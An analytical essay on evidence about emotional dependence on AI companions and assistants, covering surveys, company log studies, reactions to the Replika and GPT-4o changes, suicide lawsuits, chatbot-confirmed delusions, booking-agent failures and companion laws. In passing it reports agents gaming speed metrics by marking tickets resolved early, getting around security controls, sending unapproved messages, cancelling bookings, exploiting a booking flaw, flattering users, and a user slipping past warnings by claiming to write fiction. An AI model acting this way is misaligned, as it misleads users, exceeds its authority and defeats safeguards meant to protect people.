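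The same answer can count as dependence in one study and as harmless in another. Zhang and colleagues adapted their intensity scale from one for Facebook. It includes the statement "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available", and the average answer was 5 out of 7. Agreeing raised a person's intensity score, and higher scores were associated with higher well-being. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, treated growing sadness at the end of a week's conversations as a possible sign of dependency. Comparing rates of dependence between studies therefore requires checking which questions each study asked.

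### Attachment and addiction

Psychologists use "attachment" more narrowly than most people do, and liking someone's company isn't enough to qualify. A child attached to a parent seeks the parent out when frightened, protests at separation, and explores more confidently when the parent is near. Addiction also requires more than frequent use. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, for example, requires that people lose control over their playing, put it before other activities, and carry on despite harm, normally for at least a year.

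The 2026 *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review of 12 studies concluded that the studies establish neither. This seems right for the surveys described here. Nobody can diagnose a loss of control from a person's agreement that she would be sorry to lose an app, since many people would say the same about their car. Milton and colleagues also mention the concern that scales based on addiction classify ordinary habits as illnesses.

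This conclusion is about what the studies have shown, and some users may still be addicted. One Character.AI user surveyed by Zhang and colleagues had spent all their free time talking to characters and avoided responsibilities to do so. The user wrote that during outages, "I would obsessively refresh the page until it was back up." This account is much closer to the clinical definition of addiction than most survey answers. Another user described being addicted at first and then cutting down, which suggests that for some people the problem passes without treatment.

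Better evidence of addiction would come from interviews repeated over months that check each clinical criterion, and from records of people trying to stop. Researchers could test for attachment by measuring whether a companion's presence calms a frightened user more than a stranger's or an unfamiliar chatbot's does. Until such evidence exists, "emotional dependence" is a safer term than "addiction" because it describes people's experience without implying an illness.

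### Reports of weaker thinking

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey of American users of large language models. In it, 39 percent said they were becoming overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51 percent felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. Most were still positive about their use overall, saying for example that chatbots had helped them learn new things.

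People were less confident about others. Fifty-five percent of American adults weren't confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15 percent were.

Researchers often cite two surveys from 2025, one by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues and one by Michael Gerlich, as evidence that chatbots reduce critical thinking. Such surveys compare how much people trust or use AI with how much critical thinking they report. As with the surveys of loneliness, the direction of causation is unclear, because people who dislike checking things may be the ones who trust AI most.

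Self-reports are also a poor measure of thinking. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people's ratings of their own critical thinking didn't reflect the differences in their essays. A user who has stopped noticing errors can't report how many she missed, and someone who reports a decline may have noticed only that her work now feels easier. One programmer in the study by Milton and colleagues was more specific, saying that their coding skills had begun to atrophy as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it.

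Even when users accurately report checking an assistant less, they may not be over-relying on it. Someone who has found it right 98 times out of 100 on restaurant bookings has good reason to check its bookings less, and would report more trust and less scrutiny in a survey. The same answers from someone asking about an unfamiliar medicine would suggest over-reliance. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to ask what the task was and find out how often the assistant got it wrong.

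## Records of real conversations and delegated tasks

Unlike survey answers, chat logs don't depend on memory, but they show little of a user's life offline. Suppose the woman whose sister keeps cancelling talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year and then stops. Her log would look the same whether she had made up with her sister, switched to another app or become too ill to type.

Companies store far more conversations than anyone could read, and most users wouldn't want a stranger to read theirs. So researchers usually have a language model label the conversations, and then they count the labels.

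### How a program labels a conversation

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI classified conversations in its half of the project with MIT. The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The first five questions are whether a conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, problematic use or dependence on ChatGPT. If the model answers yes to any of them, it goes on to related, narrower questions, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether ChatGPT used a pet name like "honey". A conversation about a spreadsheet usually needs only the first five questions.

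OpenAI ran about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations. The company's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which presumably means checks rather than conversations. No person read the chats, and the researchers kept only the labels.

The main analysis covered people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most labels had appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. This may be because people who want an emotional conversation prefer to speak, rather than because speaking makes people emotional. In the randomised half of the project, where participants couldn't choose between voice and text, ChatGPT's own messages triggered the labels more often in text than in either voice version.

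### A few users with most of the emotion

OpenAI looked closely at "power users", who were among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most people triggered a typical label rarely or never. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

An average would hide the few people who often have emotional conversations. If 95 out of 100 users never have them, and they make up half of the conversations of each of the other five, the average share is 2.5 percent, even though no user has that share.

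OpenAI also compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the labels more often, which suggests the labels measure something real. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or declined for most of the heavy users but rose for a few. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in those users' lives had caused the rise.

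### From 0.15 percent to 1.2 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of all ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One such sign is an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people.

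A small error rate could account for most of that number. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users without such an attachment, that would be almost 800,000 people. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change significantly. The true number could also be higher, because the detector could miss someone who is deeply attached to a chatbot but only ever tells it about her day.

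Even the users OpenAI flagged seem to send mostly ordinary messages. If they write as much as other users, about one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment (0.03 / 0.15). If they write more, as seems likely, the proportion is lower.

### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic studied how often conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They used 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations where these problems hardly arise, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table shows how often conversations were rated severe, according to Anthropic's summary.

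| What the model rated | What counts as severe | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion of beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distortion of value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distortion of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis, for example | 1 in 300 |
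| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | The user can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority | The user submits to Claude's judgement completely | 1 in 3,900 |

The three kinds of distortion were more likely in conversations that involved vulnerability, attachment, dependence or deference to authority, though the researchers don't treat any of these as harmful in itself.

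Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. A count of conversations can't be converted directly into a count of people. Suppose each user has five conversations a week and one conversation in 1,200 shows severe attachment. If those conversations all come from different people, 0.42 percent of users are severely attached. The share falls to 0.08 percent if the same people show it in all five of their conversations. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent lies in between, but the two companies also define attachment differently, so the estimates don't confirm each other.

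The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

Rates also depend heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe risks of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent of those on software development. Because software development makes up about 40 percent of Claude's use, the overall rates greatly understate the risk for people who ask about their relationships.

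In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to someone they were romantically interested in, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude wrote complete messages, including the emojis, and gave instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". The users seem to have sent the messages with little or no change and come straight back for the next one. This differs from delegating a ticket purchase because the person receiving the messages is getting to know Claude rather than the user.

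About 0.018 percent of all conversations contained signs that a user had taken a distorted action based on what Claude wrote, such as sending a relative a message Claude had drafted and returning to say "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, since many people who regret a message never come back to say so. That is plausible, but the model may also have flagged some conversations wrongly, because a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have learnt something true.

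Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. Ratings were below average when users had apparently acted against their values, but not when they had acted on a false belief. These ratings are evidence from real use for part of the loop that Cheng and colleagues proposed, in which users reward flattery and developers train on the rewards. People usually rate a conversation before they have sent the message drafted in it and seen how it is received.

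Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become riskier, people may have started to confide in it more, or the mix of users who rate conversations may have changed.

### Who can see the logs

Both companies studied their own products, so they decided what to measure, what counted as severe and whether to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same chats. OpenAI released its estimate in an announcement that an update had reduced undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80 percent. Clinicians recruited by the company compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found a 42 percent reduction. The larger figure is more favorable to OpenAI, but both can be right because the comparisons involve different models and conversations.

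Anthropic also reported that users like the riskier conversations more, which reflects badly on a common way of training chatbots. This finding deserves more trust than either company's claim that serious problems are rare, because publishing it was against Anthropic's interest and it depends less on where the company set the threshold for a serious problem.

Real chats are private, so researchers outside the companies have to find other material. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon team that wants to recognise when attachment to a chatbot is becoming dangerous. The team is reading court documents and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users.

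### Reliance and over-reliance in donated chats

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Georgia Tech, the University of Southern California and Zhejiang University, used chats donated by users to distinguish reliance on companions from over-reliance. Comfort can't be wrong in the way a reservation can, so the team defines emotional over-reliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy.

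They analysed 114 chat histories from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, after removing 41 that consisted only of role-play. Three to five people coded each history for 14 behaviours. The team then tested how well three openly available language models could detect them. The table gives the best F1 score for each behaviour. F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

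| The user... | Histories (of 114) | Times coded | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats the chatbot as a real companion | 58 | 457 | 0.70 |
| talks about their private life | 35 | 608 | 0.85 |
| trusts its personal advice | 22 | 201 | 0.91 |
| depends on it for comfort | 16 | 178 | 0.78 |
| lets it judge emotional matters | 13 | 87 | 0.93 |
| takes on emotions from it | 9 | 32 | 0.91 |
| is upset when it doesn't play its role | 8 | 42 | 0.77 |
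| is distressed after a conflict with it | 6 | 24 | 0.78 |
| says only the chatbot can meet their needs | 5 | 16 | 0.96 |
| feels no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| feels less alone | 4 | 7 | 1.00 |
| makes it part of their identity | 3 | 26 | 0.91 |
| fears losing its affection | 2 | 27 | 0.96 |
| returns compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At least one behaviour appeared in 72 of the histories (63.2 percent), but in only 9.8 percent of users' messages. As at OpenAI, a few people accounted for most of the coded messages, with five histories containing 61 percent of them.

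This doesn't mean that almost two thirds of these users over-relied on their companions, because the two most common behaviours, treating the chatbot as a companion and talking about one's private life, are what the apps are for. Feeling less alone is the benefit the randomised trials tested for. The behaviours closest to the team's definition, such as having no need for other people or returning compulsively, were rare. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour proves dependence or harm.

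The coders recorded harm separately, and only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. They found harm in 12 histories (10.5 percent), mostly negative emotions and dependency. In one, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He replied that it wasn't listening and that he was heartbroken.

The detectors met the team's standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They entirely missed the other two, feeling no need for others and returning compulsively. These are among the clearest signs of over-reliance, but the data contained only six examples of them. The scores for the 12 are somewhat inflated because the team tried many combinations of models and instructions and reported the best one for each behaviour.

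The test also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because users depended on the chatbot for comfort in one in five test messages but in only about 1.4 percent of messages in the actual chats. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of such messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Its alarms would be right 80 percent of the time in the test but only about 19 percent of the time in the actual chats, so a company that interrupted users at every alarm would mostly interrupt people whose messages didn't show this dependence.

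### Complaints about delegated tasks

When an assistant acts for its user, the chat log may not show what went wrong, because the assistant can report success after a failure. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Georgia Tech therefore studied what users complained about afterwards. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026 and sorted the failures into 23 categories. A language model found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. Its labels were right about 95 percent of the time, but it missed about a third of the failures.

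Some complaints could come from anyone who uses an assistant. One agent gave a user the names, reservation times and party sizes of other customers. Another said it couldn't send email, although it was connected to the user's Gmail account. A third, which handled customer support, marked requests as resolved before customers confirmed their problems were fixed, because its operators judged it on speed.

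Most of the material, however, is about programming. The largest communities were for people who write code with agents or run models on their own computers, and communities for other uses were tiny. The 4,367 posts also can't establish a failure rate, because people don't post about every task that goes well.

To find out which failures are common, the researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegate tasks to agents, 45 percent of them software engineers. When asked to recall an example, only half described a specific failure. The researchers then gave each person written scenarios for five of the categories. The table compares the share of Reddit complaints with the number of people who recognised the failure from their own experience.

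| The agent... | Share of complaints | Had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| keeps running without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| sounds surer than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| meets the target but misses the point | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| agrees with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
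| gets around a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Sycophancy was among the most widely experienced failures but one of the least reported. It rarely makes anyone lose several hours, so few people post about it.

Participants rated getting around security controls and exposing private information as the most serious failures, at over 4 on a five-point scale. They generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 categories). Participants rated written scenarios, so the ratings don't measure how often people miss such failures in practice. They may also have judged some failures to be serious because those failures are hard to notice.

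People who had experienced a failure found it less serious and easier to notice than those who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and they were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people give less weight to risks they learn about from experience than to risks they learn about from a description. Part of the difference may simply arise because people can only report failures they noticed. If an agent leaked someone's address and he never found out, he would count as never having experienced a leak.

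News reports contain a different selection of failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both with systems that involved the user at every step and with systems that worked largely alone, but the systems differed in how much the user could still see, stop or undo. These databases collect cases that caused harm or controversy, so they probably over-represent serious failures, just as Reddit over-represents annoyances.

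### Supervision after hundreds of sessions

Usage records can also show whether people watch an agent less closely as they get used to it. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Decoder reports that new users let it act without asking for any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to Anthropic's analysis, the share exceeds 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners.

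*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents rather than a loss of supervision. That is reasonable, since a person who has seen an agent fail in a particular way knows when to step in. But users who have turned off step-by-step approvals can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and can only interrupt it, so the additional interruptions may partly replace refusals. The comparison also leaves out people who gave up on the agent early, who may have been the most careful supervisors. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted their supervision to the risk and importance of the task, but also to time pressure, which is unrelated to the agent's reliability.

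Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users of booking assistants may not show the same pattern, because they gain experience much more slowly. A programmer can reach 750 sessions within a year, while someone who books one restaurant a week would need more than 14 years. The assistant will have changed many times by then, so much of what the user has learnt about its mistakes will be out of date.

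## What happened when companions changed, users died or bookings failed

When a company changes a companion chatbot overnight, it creates a natural experiment, because the change affects many users for reasons unrelated to their own lives. If thousands of users become upset in the week of an update, breakups and illnesses can't explain it, because those don't all happen in the same week.

### Replika without erotic role-play

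On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, Replika's maker, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users, including adults who had paid for it. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that had always flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". Some users wrote online that they were heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the old version.

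Those posts are anecdotes, but the researchers also surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. They also expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. The participants were volunteers from Reddit forums about Replika, so they were probably far more devoted than the typical user.

The team also compared forum posts from before and after the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites their finding that the share of posts about mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.65 percent, which is still only about one post in 150. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* adds that negative posts remained more common for almost a month. In a survey soon after the update, users who felt their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health.

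### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut most users off from GPT-4o. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying users. It then set a shutdown date of 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. OpenAI said this was partly because the model's potential harms were hard to reduce, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*. Semafor interviewed four people with AI companions, including a 45-year-old single mother who considered herself married to hers. Some users tried to build their own copy of GPT-4o at home, Fortune (2026) reports.

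Some users experienced the loss the way people grieve a dead friend. The Decoder writes this of users generally, but the study behind its article found more varied reactions. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, 13 percent mentioned depending on it for practical things such as work, and 6 percent did both, so about two thirds expressed neither. Many people objected to losing the choice of model, especially if they were paying for it.

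The campaign combined mourning with consumer protest. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o made up 14.9 percent, and complaints or comments about OpenAI's behavior made up 15.3 percent.

Many protesters found the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim and concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have missed a familiar manner rather than empathy, and an equally empathetic replacement might not make up for its loss.

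### Measuring grief in 54,861 posts

De Freitas and his colleagues later studied both events together in a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
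| Posts about losing the chatbot that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum. This may be because the app focuses on intimate relationships, but Replika's users also had no warning, while OpenAI had announced its change in advance.

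The share of negative posts on a forum can rise even if no more people are unhappy. Suppose 100 people post once each before an update, and 13 of the posts are negative. If those 13 people write four negative posts each afterwards and everyone else still posts once, 52 of 139 posts are negative, or 37 percent. That nearly matches the rise on the Replika forum. This is an extreme case, and the surge in posts about loss suggests that many people were upset, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

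De Freitas points out that the study captured people's words, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users tend to be unusually heavy users. He doesn't consider attachment to an AI harmful in itself, but he thinks it leaves people vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

How users interpret the change may matter more than the change itself. The forum post *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* summarises an MIT Media Lab analysis of five online communities. Many users see the companion as separate from the company that runs it, so they can believe it still exists but the company has trapped or censored it. Some then get stuck trying to restore the old personality from saved chats. An offer to bring the companion back, like Luka's, could relieve these users or prolong their attempts to restore it.

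### Character.AI changes hands

Character.AI's users risked losing all their characters when the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. Character.AI says the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

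Nobody seems to have measured how users reacted, and because the characters are still there, this case cannot yet show whether users would grieve their loss. Users at least have some warning. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about the shutdown of an AI agent, explains that warning matters because people can save their conversations or plan a move to another service before the shutdown. They would not have that time if a new owner quietly changed a companion's personality.

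### Two lawsuits over deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that the product was defective and lacked adequate safeguards for children. The company expressed its condolences, announced new safety measures and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

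In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, but did not publish the terms. So no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged these thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages, that the company did nothing, and that it had removed safeguards to keep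 users engaged.

OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said Adam's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he found information elsewhere and got around ChatGPT's warnings by pretending to be writing about a character. It also said ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The case is still open, and other families have since sued OpenAI.

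Both sides may be describing the logs accurately, because over several months a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and also discourage someone from talking to his mother. One conversation with such discouragement in the logs is enough to prove that the safeguards could fail in this way, but the logs can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

A list of such cases also can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to it in their last days, and some of those conversations would look incriminating in court.

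The same arithmetic does little to show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised the rate by one percent, 720 more of its users would die each year, and national statistics wouldn't reveal the increase. Lowering the rate by one percent would save 720 lives a year, but lawsuits wouldn't include the people saved.

### Delusions that a chatbot confirms

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. By 2025, journalists had collected many apparent examples, which they often called "AI psychosis". In transcripts Futurism reviewed, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him. Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot.

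A plausible explanation is that the chatbot agrees too readily. If someone says the neighbours are sending coded messages, a friend will probably object, but a sycophantic chatbot may accept the idea and suggest what the messages mean, and the user then returns with more evidence. Anthropic's analysis of Claude's conversations shows that such exchanges also occur beyond the cases reported in newspapers.

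It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's delusion. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little and talks a great deal, and a chatbot is available all night, so heavy use can be an early symptom of the episode. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and several psychiatrists object to the term because most reports involve only delusions, without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis often includes.

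Reports differ on who is at risk. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms after long chatbot use, mostly young adults who were already vulnerable. In the Human Line Project, a support group, more than 60 percent of members had no history of mental illness. Neither group is a representative sample of chatbot users. Many people have no psychiatric history before their first episode, so the members with no such history might have become ill even without a chatbot.

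OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Schizophrenia affects about one person in 300, so if ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, more than 2.5 million of them would have it anyway. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT causes these symptoms, but it does mean that a chatbot that reinforces delusions will have many users who experience them.

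### An assistant called Instinct

The best-documented failures of booking assistants are much less serious. Several involve Instinct, an invite-only assistant that became popular among investors and start-up founders in summer 2026. Users send it requests through messaging apps.

The journalist Sanuj Bhatia used Instinct for a month. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026), he writes that it tracked flight prices, chased missing airline points and collected insurance quotes, mostly well. But it also sent a reply to a company's press officer while he was still working on it. No harm resulted, and he has since told Instinct always to ask first. Bhatia hadn't yet approved the message, whereas the students who watched OpenClaw email a professor had told it to send something. He also writes that he sometimes almost forgot he wasn't talking to a person, so even an assistant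 for errands can have some of a companion's appeal.

While Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out Instinct, more than 20 listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) reports that eBay took this for a break-in, deleted the listings, reset his password and locked the account. An assistant can get its user locked out even when it does what he wants, because it works so fast that its activity looks like a break-in.

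The two most quoted stories about Instinct have weaker support. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays them from posts on X. One user said he asked about a flight's cancellation terms and Instinct cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles said he had to pay a $200 fee for a restaurant table that Instinct booked without his permission. The article calls this a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in its text. Both stories are plausible, since an assistant looking up an airline's cancellation terms can end up one click away from cancelling. But without the booking records, nobody can tell whether the assistant misread a page or the users' requests were ambiguous.

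An assistant can also harm other customers. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes an Australian case in which an agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to jump the queue.

### Who pays for a wrong booking

Under American law, a credit card holder owes at most 50 dollars for unauthorised use of the card. A charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority from the holder. Someone who connects a card to an assistant so that it can buy things has given it at least some authority. If the bank still accepted that the restaurant charge was unauthorised, the man in Los Angeles would owe no more than 50 of the 200 dollars. Otherwise he would owe the full amount, unless the restaurant or the developer refunded him.

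Debit cards work similarly. A customer who has given someone else access to the account is responsible for that person's payments until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The law also recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" if their actions are legally attributable to the person they bind. Lawmakers wrote the card rules with dishonest people in mind, and it isn't settled how courts will apply them to an assistant that exceeds its instructions. For now, the user will probably bear the loss. The developer pays only if it has promised to or if the user wins a claim against it, though few people will sue over 200 dollars.

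United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block personal AI agents from booking flights, citing unintended purchases, account changes and use of air miles, according to a CBS report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). United also argued that letting an agent check in could break federal rules that require travellers to confirm in person that their luggage contains nothing banned.

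### What companion laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. The table shows their main requirements as enacted.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that the chatbot isn't human | All users, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours | Anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person, and all users known to be minors |
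| Reminders to take a break | None | Every three hours, for users known to be minors |
| Suicidal thoughts | The company must try to detect them and refer users to crisis services | The company must have a published procedure for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

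Both laws define a companion by what it does, such as sustaining a relationship over many conversations, instead of by how a company advertises it. They can therefore cover general-purpose chatbots, which makes sense given that Adam Raine first used one for homework.

Europe requires a similar disclosure from assistants that phone businesses. Since 2 August 2026, an assistant has had to tell the person who answers that it isn't human (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*). This rule should work better than the ones for companions, because a restaurant manager may not know the caller is an AI.

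Most companion users know they are talking to a machine, as did Weizenbaum's secretary and many of the people who felt less lonely after talking to Jessie. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling advice as AI-written made it no less persuasive. This evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have run a trial of the legally required reminders themselves, but it suggests that telling people what they already know will change little.

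The three-hour interval also misses frequent short sessions, although frequency set dependent users apart in the survey by Milton and colleagues. A teenager in California who uses an app ten times a day for 20 minutes at a time would spend over three hours on it without being due a reminder to take a break.

The effect of referrals to crisis services is harder to judge. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to them more than 100 times before he died. His case can't show that referrals are useless, because a user who called a helpline and recovered would leave no court record. From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many referrals their chatbots made, but the law doesn't require them to find out whether anyone called.
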